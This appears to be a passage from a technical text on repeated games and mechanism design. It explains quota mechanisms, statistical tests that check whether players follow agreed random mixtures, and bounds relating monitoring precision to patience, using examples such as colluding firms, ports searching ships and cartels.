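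If a voter swaps two reports, one strong and one weak, each report still appears equally often. The other voter cares only about these frequencies, because the two voters' preferences are independent. So if the swap made the first voter better off, it would do so without hurting the other. That is impossible if the rule for combining the reports is already efficient, as Jackson and Sonnenschein assume.

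The farmers' agreement lacks this protection because farmer 1 cares when farmer 2 draws water as well as how often. When farmer 2 moves a draw from one of their own mild days to one of farmer 1's dry days, farmer 2 gets 3 instead of 2, but farmer 1 loses 3. Letting players choose when to act is useful if it lets them use information that only they have and their partners care only about the frequency, but it does harm if a partner's payoff depends on the timing.

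Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that a player who is as truthful as the quota allows gets close to the target payoff over many decisions, whatever the others do, so every equilibrium gives payoffs close to the target. The result also holds when decisions come one after another, provided the block is long enough and the players are patient enough for that length. A player who has used up one type of report can't make it again in that block.

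### When reports become predictable

The argument fails if players can predict each other's reports. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows this with two colluding firms whose costs persist over time. Each period, both firms report their costs, and the one that reports the lower cost serves a single customer at the monopoly price.

Suppose the price in their example is 10. Firm 1's cost is 1 or 3, firm 2's is 2 or 4, and each stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. If both firms report honestly, firm 2 sells in a quarter of periods and earns 2 on average. Now suppose firm 2 reports the low cost exactly when firm 1 reported its high cost in the previous period. Firm 2 still reports each cost half the time. But when it reports the low cost, firm 1's cost is probably still high, so firm 2 now sells in 45 per cent of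 periods. Its average profit rises to 3.15, while firm 1's falls from 6.25 to 4.85.

Escobar and Toikka address this by checking conditional frequencies. For each pair of reports in the previous period and each current report by firm 1, they test whether firm 2's reports occur as often as they would under honest reporting. If a firm fails, its later reports are replaced with random ones that imitate its cost process. Testing only whether the two firms' reports are correlated wouldn't work, because a dishonest firm could make an honest one fail.

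Even conditional tests on individual firms can miss coordination within a group. In another of their examples, two of three firms alternate between both reporting high costs for two periods and both reporting low costs for two periods. Whatever the three firms reported in the previous period, each of the two reports a high cost half the time, as it should, but their reports always match. The test therefore also has to account for what the other firms report in the same period.

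The test needs a lot of data. With two firms and two cost levels, it divides firm 2's reports into eight groups. If the groups were equally large, the frequencies in each would have √8 (about 2.8) times as much random variation as those in the whole sample.

### How far off a quota can be

A quota also forces honest players to lie when chance gives them an unusual mix of cases. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) considers a regulator who limits how often a doctor may prescribe opioids. With 100 patients and a quota equal to the true expected share, at most five patients on average get the wrong treatment. The error per patient is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of patients.

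The error from an inaccurate quota does not shrink as the number of patients grows. If a doctor has many patients and the quota is one percentage point too low, Ball and Kattwinkel bound the error at just under 2 per cent of patients. They also prove that no way of linking the decisions can achieve the same goal across a range of possible patient populations, unless the goal ignores the private information. Of all the ways to link decisions, quotas give the best guarantee against a wrong estimate.

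One forced lie can lead to others. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original paper on this point. Suppose a player must report A, B and C once each, but the true types are A, A and B. Reporting A, C, B would take only one lie. But if being treated as C is terrible for someone of type A, the player will prefer to report A, B, C, which takes two. With m types, a player can lie up to m − 1 times as often as the quota requires. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the theorem still holds with a looser bound.

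A player's use of the quota depends on how much of it is left. In Wernerfelt (2025), *Submitting to Authority*, a worker on a fixed wage can ask to be excused from a limited number of costly tasks in each block, and the boss can insist on a limited number of them. In long blocks without discounting, a worker with k claims left and n tasks to come should use one if the current task costs more than the expected k-th highest of those n costs. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and ten tasks remain, this threshold is about 82 with two claims left and 55 with five. Wernerfelt finds that this flexibility makes both sides better off than a fixed threshold would. Impatience lowers the threshold, and at the end of the block workers use any leftover claims to skip tasks they should have done.

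### What the remedies cost

Hiding the running count from players prevents both coasting and giving up, provided somebody else keeps the records and players can't work out the count from their payoffs. It can't work if the count consists of a player's own deliberate actions, because the player can keep track of them, just as Farmer 2 knows how many days of water are left without looking at the meter.

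Players could instead make the end of the window unpredictable, for example by closing it with probability 1/20 after each period. The average length is still 20 periods, but a player with a clean record can no longer be certain that only four remain. However, some windows become very long, so with a cutoff of five, honest players would fail 12.7 per cent of windows instead of 4.3 per cent. Bringing the rate back below 4.3 per cent requires a cutoff of eight, which gives players more room to defect in short windows. A random end also does not restrain a player who has already failed.

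Radner suggests dealing with that player by lengthening the penalty phase the further the agent falls short of the quota. In the running example, an extra 2.5 units for each bad record after the fifth is enough to stop players giving up, because a defection then adds at least 1 to the expected penalty. Honest players rarely have that many bad records, so the extra loss is only about 0.002 per period. But a player with 20 bad records would have to face a penalty of about 69 units, and at δ = 0.98 the players can impose at most 50.

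Radner suggests giving an agent who has already met the quota a share of the proceeds from any further successes. The equivalent here would be a bonus of 2.5 units for each bad record below four. An honest player would collect about 5.1 units per window, or 0.26 per period, which somebody would have to pay. If the partner can pay it, the players could have charged each other for each bad record from the start and would not have needed a window. A bonus that depends on luck also removes some of the protection that a fixed wage gives Radner's agent. Radner expected his two changes to improve efficiency but didn't know whether they would make the reviews the best available.

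With overlapping windows, the players check the last 20 periods after every period. The count never resets, so a bad record late in one window still counts in the next. But checking more often causes more false alarms. An honest player's rolling count rises from four to five about once every 140 periods, while with separate windows an honest player fails a review about once every 460 periods. A player who can see the rolling count also knows when an old bad record is about to drop out, and can wait until then to defect.

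## Testing whether a player follows an agreed random mixture

Suppose two ports agree that each will search half of the ships it receives, choosing them at random. A search costs the port that makes it but deters smugglers who supply both markets. Each port handles one ship per period and can see whether the other port searched its ship.

Because the agreed action is mixed, one unsearched ship doesn't prove that a port has broken the agreement. Even an honest port has about a one in a thousand chance of leaving ten in a row unsearched. Gossner (1995) points out in *The Folk Theorem for Finitely Repeated Games with Mixed Strategies* that a threat to punish disobedience therefore can't force a player to randomise.

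### When players need to randomise

Players can often avoid the problem by agreeing on a fixed schedule. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, two players who each cooperate with probability 0.8 average 1.8. They get the same average from a 25-period rotation in which both cooperate 16 times, each defects alone four times and both defect once. Everyone knows what each player should do in each period, so an ordinary trigger strategy can enforce the schedule.

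Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, show that schedules can replace lotteries exactly, even with discounting. If the stage game has m combinations of actions and the discount factor δ is above 1 − 1/m, then for each lottery over those combinations, some fixed sequence gives the same average payoffs. To build the sequence, the players keep a discounted tally of how much each combination has been used and always play the one furthest behind its target. Patient players can also arrange the sequence so that the payoffs still to come stay close to the target at every date, because otherwise a player whose best periods had passed might prefer to quit.

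Some punishments must be unpredictable to work, just as a port that searched every second ship would miss smugglers who knew the schedule. Suppose a punisher chooses left or right, and the player being punished gets 1 for guessing the choice correctly and 0 otherwise. That player gets 1 every time if the punisher is predictable, but only 1/2 on average if the punisher tosses a coin.

Randomising can also make deviations easier to detect. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, give a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. A defection lowers this probability by only 0.1 if the other player cooperates, but by 0.7 if the other player also defects. If both players agree to defect occasionally, any extra defections therefore become easier to detect.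 For very patient players, this raises the best equal payoff from 1 to about 1.04.

### Comparing frequencies window by window

Capitaine and colleagues propose two tests for agreements that do need randomness. The simpler one divides the game into windows of L periods. At the end of each window, the players add up the absolute differences between the observed and agreed frequencies of each player's actions. If any player's sum reaches the tolerance d, everyone switches forever to an equilibrium of the stage game. Otherwise, they discard the counts and start again.

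The bound used earlier to choose a window length limits the chance that an honest player fails the test, but it applies to a whole window. When a player reconsiders partway through a window, the proof gives only a weaker bound, with half the exponent. The design below allows for this.

The test doesn't have to catch every deviation, because passing it limits what a deviator can gain. If one port departs from the agreement while the other keeps to it, the other's choices are still random, so the deviator can't exploit them by timing its searches. By contrast, the farmer could choose the dry days to draw water because the other farmer's turns were fixed in advance. With the ports, ignoring discounting, the deviator's expected payoff over the window depends only on how often it searches. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the frequencies are within d of the agreed ones, it gains at most d per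 period, plus the 3(1 − δ^L) allowed earlier for the order of its actions.

A port can gain more than that by failing the test, but then it loses the benefits of the agreement from the next window on. This deters it if δ^L is at least

(best payoff − target payoff − Δ)/(best payoff − punishment payoff),

where Δ is the sum of these two limits on undetected gains.

The resulting equilibrium is approximate in two ways. No player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy, and this only has to hold after histories that are likely if everyone complies. At each date, Capitaine and colleagues exclude histories with a total probability of at most ε. They call this a high-probability subgame perfect equilibrium.

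The proof excludes histories in which the current window has already gone badly. A port that has searched far too few ships to pass can no longer avoid punishment, so it would stop searching, like the players who gave up in the twenty-period review. Subgame perfection normally rules out plans that players would abandon in such situations. The threat of punishment is still credible because the definition covers every history in which punishment has begun, and no player can then gain by departing from a stage-game equilibrium.

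For a given ε, Capitaine and colleagues set the tolerance at ε/16 and the window at

L = (258K²/ε²) × log(126KN/ε²),

rounded up. If δ^L lies between 1 − ε/16 and 1 − ε/32, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium of this kind, and each player gets at least 1 − ε times the target payoff.

With two players, two actions and ε = 0.1, a window lasts about 1.1 million periods, and 1 − δ must be between roughly 3 and 6 billionths. If each port received one ship a day, the first review would come after 3,000 years. If automated traders acted every second, a window would last 13 days, and this range of δ would correspond to an annual interest rate of about 9 to 19 per cent.

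These figures are sufficient for every game with two players and two actions, but they are far more demanding than most of those games require. In the ports' agreement, the design allows the share of searches to differ from 50 per cent by about 0.3 percentage points. Honest ports would exceed that by chance in about one window in 13 billion.

Honest players are certain to be punished eventually, however rare false alarms are, because each window carries the same positive chance of failure. This holds if the agreed actions are random and the tolerance isn't so wide that the test is nearly meaningless. The loss is small because the punishment usually lies far in the future. But the certainty of punishment also explains why δ^L has an upper limit. Players who are too patient for their window care about the endless punishment that follows a false alarm, as they did under grim trigger with noisy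 records. Capitaine and colleagues concede that inevitable punishment may be unacceptable where fairness matters or players dislike risk.

### A score that is never reset

Their other test keeps a running score for each player and can raise an alarm in any period. The players use a port's past actions to forecast its next one, adding one to the count of each action so that no forecast is zero. They then multiply the port's score by

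forecast probability of the action taken/agreed probability of that action.

The score starts at 1. The first forecast is 50/50, so it leaves the score unchanged. If the port doesn't search its first ship, the forecast probability that it will skip the next one is 2/3. Another skip then multiplies the score by 4/3, and a search multiplies it by 2/3. Statisticians call this kind of score an e-process.

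For a 50/50 agreement, the score after n periods with k skipped searches works out to 2^n/((n + 1) × C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of n. Only the counts matter:

| Periods | Score if the port skips half | Score if the port skips 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| **30** | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| **50** | 0.17 | 9.8 |
| **70** | 0.15 | 43 |

If the port is honest, each action occurs with its agreed probability. When the multiplier is averaged over the possible actions, the agreed probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the forecasts, which is 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of reaching c, however long the game lasts.

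The players punish when any player's score reaches N/γ. Each honest player has at most a γ/N chance of ever reaching this threshold, so the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most γ. For two ports and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 40. The CUSUM score described earlier can't guarantee this. It never falls below zero, so an honest player always stays within reach of the alarm and will eventually set it off.

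Now suppose a port skips 70 per cent of searches. If the other port knew this rate in advance and used it as the forecast, the logarithm of the score would grow on average by

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

per period. It has to reach log 40, or 3.69, which takes about 45 periods. A port that must learn the rate from the counts makes poor forecasts at first, and the alarm takes about 70 periods if the skips stay close to 70 per cent.

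Capitaine and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is at most

10 × log(1/γ)/ε² + C × (1 + |log w|)/ε⁵,

where ε is the size of the deviation (half the sum of the absolute differences in frequencies), w is the smallest probability in the agreement and C is a constant they don't calculate. Here ε is 0.2, and the first term alone is about 750 periods. The bound therefore guarantees that detection takes finite time on average, but it isn't a good forecast of how long.

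The theorem for this test uses an approximate Nash equilibrium. If δ meets the condition given at the start, with the discount factor raised to the power of the longest expected detection time, each player gets at least 1 − γ times the target payoff and can gain at most ε + γ by deviating, where ε is the smallest deviation the test has to detect.

### Cheating that varies over time

The theorem applies only to players who switch to another fixed mixture and stay with it. Capitaine and colleagues impose this restriction because no test is good at detecting every possible departure from an agreement.

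A port with a long honest record can exploit the score. A port that skipped every search from the beginning would set off the alarm after nine periods. If it first handled 1,000 ships honestly, searching exactly half, it could skip 125 searches in a row, and only the 126th would set off the alarm. At the start of the game, this opportunity is too distant to be worth much to a port with ordinary patience, but a port that has already built up the record may be tempted to use it, which is why the strategies aren't subgame perfect.

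A port that watches its score can also cheat and stop just before the threshold. Without setting off the alarm, it can skip at most 66 of the first 100 searches, 558 of the first 1,000 and 5,200 of the first 10,000. The excess over the agreed 50% falls from 16 percentage points to 2, so I suspect the continuous test deters patient players from more kinds of cheating than the theorem covers. A proof would have to account for the larger gains possible early on.

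The batch test avoids the problem of old evidence by discarding it, at the price of repeated chances for a false alarm.

| | Continuous test | Batch test |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Everything since the start | The current window |
| **Deviations covered** | Fixed mixtures | All |
| **Chance that honest players are ever punished** | At most γ | 1 |
| **Approximate equilibrium** | Nash | Subgame perfect, except after unlikely histories |

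### The right frequency in a predictable order

A port can pass both tests without randomising. If it searches every second ship, it matches the agreed frequency exactly, so it passes every batch test (if L is even) and its running score never reaches 40. It does slightly better than a port that randomises, because randomising risks a false alarm. Similarly, a port that has searched too few ships early in a window has a reason to catch up before the end.

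This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the port gains almost nothing by it in the stage game. But the ports agreed to randomise so that smugglers couldn't predict their searches, and the tests measure only how often they search. To test unpredictability too, the ports would have to look at sequences, such as how often one search directly follows another, or at whether anyone else has anticipated their choices.

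### Punishers who have to randomise

The theorems of Capitaine and colleagues cover only payoffs that are at least as high as those of the equilibrium used as punishment and that come from players randomising independently. Two drivers who want to share a narrow bridge equally, for example, would do better to take turns, because independent coin tosses would sometimes send both onto it at once. Capitaine and colleagues describe their results more broadly, as covering every feasible payoff above the players' minimum.

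The higher payoff floor makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can matter a great deal in other games. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which player 1 gets a payoff of 1 in the stage-game equilibrium, while player 2 could hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing actions L and R with equal probability. R is always better for player 2 than L, so when player 2 is supposed to punish by mixing equally, they would prefer to play R every time, and nobody could detect this from a single action.

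Fudenberg and Maskin solve this without a test by adjusting each punisher's later payoffs to cancel exactly what the punisher gained or lost from the actions actually taken. If δ = 0.99 and the punishment lasts ten periods, a punisher whose payoff averaged 1 more per period during the punishment gets about 0.106 less per period afterwards. The punisher is then indifferent among all the actions in the mixture, and so is willing to randomise as agreed. The exact folk theorem for public signals relies on continuation payoffs in a similar way.

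Gossner does use a test, in games with a known last period. Players punish a deviator for a fixed number of periods and then examine each punisher's actions. The test counts combinations of the players' actions rather than each punisher's actions alone. For every combination, it compares the number of times it occurred with the number of times the other players chose their part of it, multiplied by the probability with which the punisher was supposed to choose theirs. It adds up the absolute differences and divides by the length of the punishment.

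In the guessing game, suppose the punisher alternates between left and right for 100 periods, and the other player notices the pattern and guesses correctly every time. The punisher chooses each side 50 times and so passes a test of frequencies. But the punisher chooses left in all 50 periods when the other player guesses left, and should do so in only about 25 of them. The counts for all four combinations of choice and guess are off by 25, which gives Gossner's measure a value of 1, while an honest punisher's value would be close to 0.

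Gossner proves two properties that make the test fair and useful:

- A punisher who randomises as agreed almost always passes if the punishment is long enough, whatever the other players do. Nobody can frame an honest punisher, because the others must act before they know the outcome of the punisher's coin toss.
- If all the punishers pass, the player being punished gets an average payoff close to the minimum. In the guessing game, a tolerance of 0.1 limits that player to 0.55.

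Punishers who pass the test receive a reward at the end of the game. Gossner shows that if the reward is large enough, no punisher will choose a plan with more than a small chance of failing. This keeps the punishment severe, even though he doesn't specify exactly how the punishers act during it. It also lets him prove that an exact subgame perfect equilibrium exists, where Capitaine and colleagues get an approximate one.

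The players need a way to deliver the rewards at the end of the game, when no later periods remain. Gossner assumes that each player has two stage-game equilibria with different payoffs, so the last periods can go well or badly for that player without anyone wanting to deviate. He also assumes that the set of payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. In a long enough game, the players can then get close to any feasible payoffs above the minimum that mixed punishments can enforce. The prisoner's dilemma has only one stage-game equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

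### Indifference depends on the exact discount factor

Future payoffs can make a player indifferent between actions only if they are matched to the player's patience. Suppose that skipping a search raises a port's payoff by 1 today and lowers it by 1.01 in the next period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the future loss is worth about 1 today, so the port is indifferent and willing to randomize. With δ = 0.98, the loss is worth only 0.99 today, so the port never searches. With δ = 0.995, it is worth 1.005, so the port always searches.

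Cavounidis and colleagues study how much cooperation is possible when players don't know the discount factor precisely. They call strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if they are an equilibrium for every discount factor above some level. An agreement to rotate among definite actions can easily meet this condition, because each player strictly prefers to comply, even if their patience changes slightly.

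Random actions are much harder to sustain. A player who randomises between two actions must expect the same total payoff from both. The difference between the two totals is the difference in today's payoff plus terms in δ, δ² and so on. If this total difference is zero for a whole range of discount factors, it must be zero for all of them, including δ = 0, where only today's payoff counts. The two actions must therefore give the player the same payoff today, because later rewards can't make up for a difference across the whole range.

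This rules out the coin toss between L and R, since R is better for player 2 today. The harshest remaining punishment has player 2 choose L with probability 3/4 and a third action, M, with probability 1/4, which holds player 1's payoff to 3/4. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for players who see every realised action, using this higher minimum, the lowest payoff that punishments satisfying the condition can impose.

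When players see only noisy public signals, equal payoffs today are usually not enough to make a player willing to randomize. Future actions must depend on the signals to deter cheating, and different actions generally produce different signals, so a player who is indifferent today will prefer one action for its effect on the future. Without a public lottery, the only possibilities left in almost every game of this kind are actions chosen without randomizing and equilibria of the stage game. If each player instead sees private signals with independent errors, the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

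The batch test doesn't meet this standard either, because its equilibrium is approximate and breaks down if the players become too patient for their window. But it doesn't require exact indifference, so for a given window and tolerance, the guarantee holds while 1 − δ varies by a factor of about two. In the example with ε = 0.1, the ports could therefore be wrong about each other's patience by a few billionths. That margin is wide relative to the 3 to 6 billionths required, but very narrow for anyone trying to estimate a discount factor.

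## How much patience and precision any design needs

The ports' batch test needed windows of a million periods, but another design might work with shorter ones. To find what every design needs, we can start with players who are patient enough for any design.

### When a few false alarms cost nothing

A player who doesn't discount cares only about the long-run average payoff, and a finite number of punishments doesn't change that average. The players therefore need a test that honest players fail only finitely often and that makes every lasting deviation unprofitable.

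Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, found one for offences that people can also commit by accident, such as leaving some income off a tax return. The authorities see the offence but not whether it was deliberate. They punish it only if the person's past frequency of offences exceeds the accident rate, a, by more than an allowance that shrinks over time. After t periods, the allowance is

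√(2k × a(1 − a) × log(log t)/t),

where k is a constant above 1.

The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average can stray by chance. Over infinitely many periods, an honest player's average will rise more than any fixed number of standard deviations above its mean infinitely often. But the law implies that, with probability 1, honest players will cross a limit of √(2k × log(log t)) standard deviations only finitely often. This limit rises so slowly that the allowance still shrinks to zero.

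With k = 1.1, the running example gives these limits:

| Periods so far | Highest tolerated share of bad records | Standard deviations above the honest average | Defections that raise the average to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 15.5% | 1.8 | 14 |
| **10,000** | 10.7% | 2.2 | about 170 |
| **1,000,000** | 10.07% | 2.4 | about 1,800 |

The number of defections a player can hide keeps growing, but their share of all periods falls from 14 per cent to 0.2 per cent and then towards zero. Exact efficiency follows because, on average, honest players lose nothing from their few punishments and a deviator gains nothing from such rare defections.

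Rubinstein also explains why simpler allowances fail. If the allowance stayed at two percentage points, a player in the running example could defect in 4 per cent of periods forever and face only finitely many punishments. With no allowance, even honest players would face infinitely many punishments. An allowance that shrinks more slowly than the formula also works, as long as it tends to zero.

In Rubinstein's model, a deliberate offence always appears on the record. *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard* (Rubinstein and Yaari, 1983) extends the idea to an insurer who sees a property owner's claims but not how carefully the owner prevents damage. Full insurance removes the owner's reason to be careful. The insurer therefore offers a low premium while the average past claim stays within a shrinking allowance, and otherwise charges so much that the owner would do better uninsured.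 An insurer who sticks to this policy can sustain any agreement that both sides prefer to no insurance.

The high premium lasts only until the owner's record recovers, so the owner has a reason to take proper care after any history. Rubinstein and Yaari also describe an alternative, suggested by Robert Aumann and Abraham Neyman, in which each test has a lower false alarm probability than the last. For example, if the nth test has a false alarm probability of 0.05/n², the probabilities add up to about 0.08. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite sum ensures that honest players fail only finitely often. The drawback is that punishment no longer ends when the record recovers.

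*Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner, 1986) shows that partners who see only a joint result, such as profit, can also sustain efficient actions. This is why the partnership that stays inefficient at every δ below 1 becomes efficient when δ equals 1.

If players discount the future at all, an early false alarm lowers a player's total discounted payoff and a temporary gain raises it. In the running example, if every record can occur whatever the players do, and the players can't pay each other, they can approach a payoff of 2 each but never reach it.

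### A limit on every equilibrium

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, calculate how strong the incentives of players who discount can be. In any Nash equilibrium, and for any way of deviating,

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The terms on both sides are averages over the whole game, with earlier periods weighted more heavily because of discounting.

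- The deviation gain is what a player would add to their current payoffs by deviating in the same way throughout, such as defecting whenever they should cooperate.
- Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the records. For each possible record, one takes the change in its probability, squares it and divides by its probability without the deviation. The sum over all records is the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.
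- The payoff variance is the variance of the player's one-period payoff over the course of the game when everyone complies.

In the running example, defecting in a period of cooperation has a detectability of

0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1 ≈ 1.78.

The bad record contributes 1.6 of this. Because it is rare under cooperation, it is much stronger evidence than a good record.

If the right side of the inequality is small, no player can gain much by deviating, so the players' average behaviour must be close to an equilibrium of the stage game, and in that sense they cannot really cooperate.

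The limit applies to triggers, reviews and running scores alike, whether the records are public or private. To prove this, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a mediator who sees every record and privately recommends actions, while the players see only their own actions and the recommendations. The mediator could reproduce the outcome of any other arrangement, including one that reports only totals at the end of each window. A limit that holds with the mediator therefore holds for every design using the same records. The proof assumes that every record is possible after every action, so it does not cover error-free counts.

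### Where the variance comes from

The less a record reveals, the more continuation payoffs must vary with it to deter a defection. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their variance must be at least

[(1 − δ)/δ]² × gain²/detectability.

In the running example, this is 0.0069 at δ = 0.9. The gap of 0.28 calculated earlier between the continuation payoffs after a good and a bad record produces exactly this variance.

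A lower continuation payoff has to come from lower payoffs in later periods. Each new period of cooperation requires new variation in continuation payoffs, on top of the variation that earlier records have caused. Payoffs are bounded, so the players can't keep postponing the periods with lower payoffs.

Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these requirements with the law of total variance, which separates the variance already caused by past records from the variance that new records add. They find that the variance of one-period payoffs must on average be at least

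(1 − δ)/δ × gain²/detectability.

One factor of (1 − δ)/δ has disappeared. A continuation payoff averages payoffs over many periods, so changing it by a given amount requires more variation in those payoffs. Replacing the period-by-period terms with averages over the whole game and rearranging then gives the limit.

Because of the square root, reducing 1 − δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the future a hundred times as important relative to today but raises the limit on the deviation gain only tenfold. The players could make their whole future depend on one record, but they can't do that with every record. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, illustrates this with a review strategy. In the longest useful review, which lasts about 1/(1 − δ) periods, a single record decides the result with a probability of at most about √(1 − δ).

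### The least defection the running example allows

Suppose each player has a separate record and the players use only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Let x be the share of discounted time they spend cooperating. A player who always defects gains 1 during cooperation and nothing otherwise, so the deviation gain is x. Detectability is 1.78x, since there is no deviation to detect while both are defecting anyway. One-period payoffs are 2 for a share x of the time and 1 for the rest, which gives a variance of x(1 − x). The inequality then becomes

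1 − x ≥ (1 − δ)/(1.78δ).

The left side is the share of discounted time spent in mutual defection. The first row below gives its minimum, and the other rows cover cases where a defection changes the record less.

| Chance of a bad record if a player defects instead of cooperating | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 instead of 0.1** | 6.3% | 0.57% | 0.06% |
| **0.3 instead of 0.1** | 25% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
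| **0.11 instead of 0.1** | no cooperation possible | no cooperation possible | 90% |

Halving the effect of a defection on the record cuts detectability to a quarter of its value, so the minimum quadruples. In the last row, the records have full rank, yet players with δ = 0.99 can't use them to cooperate at all.

Actual designs can waste much more than the minimum. Under the twenty-period review at δ = 0.99, which monitored only one player, the players spent about 7.5 per cent of discounted time in mutual defection, around thirteen times the minimum.

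Players can, in principle, lose less by sometimes letting one of them defect alone. A lone defection creates more variance than mutual defection but reduces the pair's total payoff by only half as much. If each player is the lone defector equally often, the smallest possible loss at δ = 0.99 falls from 0.0057 to 0.0011 per player.

### When cooperation is possible

The limit suggests comparing detectability with 1 − δ, because cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near-converse for games with a separate, independent public record of each player's action. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, the players can sustain any payoffs that improve on equilibria of the stage game, except those very close to the edge of the set of such payoffs. The result requires a set of payoffs with as many dimensions as there are players, as in the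 1994 folk theorem.

The probability of every record must also be large relative to 1 − δ. If nearly all the evidence came from an extremely rare record, then when that record appeared, the players would have to change continuation payoffs by more than the game allows.

The 1994 theorem fixes the records first and then requires players to be patient enough. Here, one threshold for the two ratios covers every system of separate records, so it also applies when players become more patient while their records get worse.

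The necessary and sufficient conditions can still be far apart. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a prisoner's dilemma with very short periods in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0. For the players to average 0.9 each, detectability must be at least 2 times 1 − δ, and about 340 times 1 − δ is sufficient. In the running example, the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is 17.8 at δ = 0.9 and 178 at δ = 0.99.

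### Adjusting payoffs often or pooling records

In games with finitely many actions, very patient players gain little from pooling records if they can transfer payoff instead. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds that this result depends on the shape of the set of feasible payoffs, and that pooling is even less useful in many games with finer choices.

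In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff of 2 each lies at a corner of the set of feasible payoffs. Any transfer away from it immediately lowers the total payoff, since one player loses 2 for every 1 the other gains. Firms that can vary their output continuously may instead face a smoothly curved edge. Small transfers along such an edge lose very little, as in the proof of the 1994 theorem, but a review makes rare, large adjustments, which do not benefit from the curvature.

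The table shows what the shortfall from efficiency is proportional to as δ approaches 1:

| | Corner | Smoothly curved edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Small transfers after every record** | √(1 − δ) | 1 − δ |
| **Pooling records in long reviews** | √[(1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ))] | √[(1 − δ)/(−log(1 − δ))] |

When 1 − δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the shortfall under small transfers falls to a tenth of its earlier size at a corner and a hundredth on a curved edge. Under reviews, it falls to about a fourteenth in both cases. No other strategy beats reviews at a corner or small transfers on a curved edge by more than a constant factor.

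Sugaya and Wolitzky confirm that reviews have an advantage at a corner, using a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player is tempted to defect. If players can transfer money freely, the edge of the feasible payoff set is a straight line and transfers waste nothing. That is why the players who paid each other 2.5 after a bad record could reach exactly 2 each with δ as low as 0.71.

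As Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge, constant factors may matter more when δ is not very close to 1, so a review could still be the better choice in practice.

### Larger groups need more information

A group's records may contain less information about each member as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study groups in which each member's action leads to an individual outcome with some random error, and the public signal depends on those outcomes. They measure precision by the channel capacity, C, the most that the signal can reveal on average about all the outcomes together. A signal with m possible values has a capacity of at most log m.

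With N members, if (1 − δ)N/C is too large, cooperation cannot be sustained when the average member has much to gain from deviating. A few members may still have strong incentives to cooperate. For example, information about a single seller can support honest trade with any number of buyers if only the seller is tempted to cheat.

This result depends on the random errors. Without them, a signal that showed only whether anybody had defected could support cooperation in a group of any size, because one defection would always change it. But if each of 100 cooperating members has a 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome, the signal shows no defection in only about one period in 38,000, so one more defection almost never changes the signal.

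A signal with two values has a capacity of at most log 2, or 0.69, however large the group is, so if the group grows tenfold, 1 − δ must fall to about a tenth of its value to keep the ratio the same. A separate rating for each member avoids this, because capacity then grows with the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits, which publish each member's outcome with a fixed probability, also support cooperation if (1 − δ)N × log N/C is small enough, so their impossibility result is nearly as strong as possible.

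Punishing the whole group requires far more patience. Suppose a member gains 1 by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each member 1 more per period than mutual defection, whatever the size of the group. After each period, everyone is punished if the number of bad records reaches a cutoff. The table uses the running example's error rates and the lowest cutoff at which the loss from false alarms is at most half the benefit of cooperation.

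| Group size | Bad records that trigger punishment | Penalty needed for each member |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 25 |
| **10** | 6 | about 3,000 |
| **20** | 11 | about 700,000 |

The penalty can't exceed 1/(1 − δ), so twenty members would need δ above 0.999998. If each member had their own record and their own penalty, a penalty of 2.5 would be enough in a group of any size. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, with random errors, 1/(1 − δ) must grow almost exponentially with group size for collective punishments to provide any real incentive.

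Large cartels do seem to punish members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention Quebec's government-approved maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each producer's sales and can fine those who break its rules or impound their syrup.

### Why acting more often is not the same as being patient

Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1, but the players also learn less in each period. Suppose they divide each period of the running example into 100 shorter ones, each with a hundredth of the original detectability. This raises δ from 0.9 to about 0.999, but the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ falls slightly, from 17.8 to 16.9. If δ had risen this much with the original detectability in each period, the ratio would have been about 1,700.

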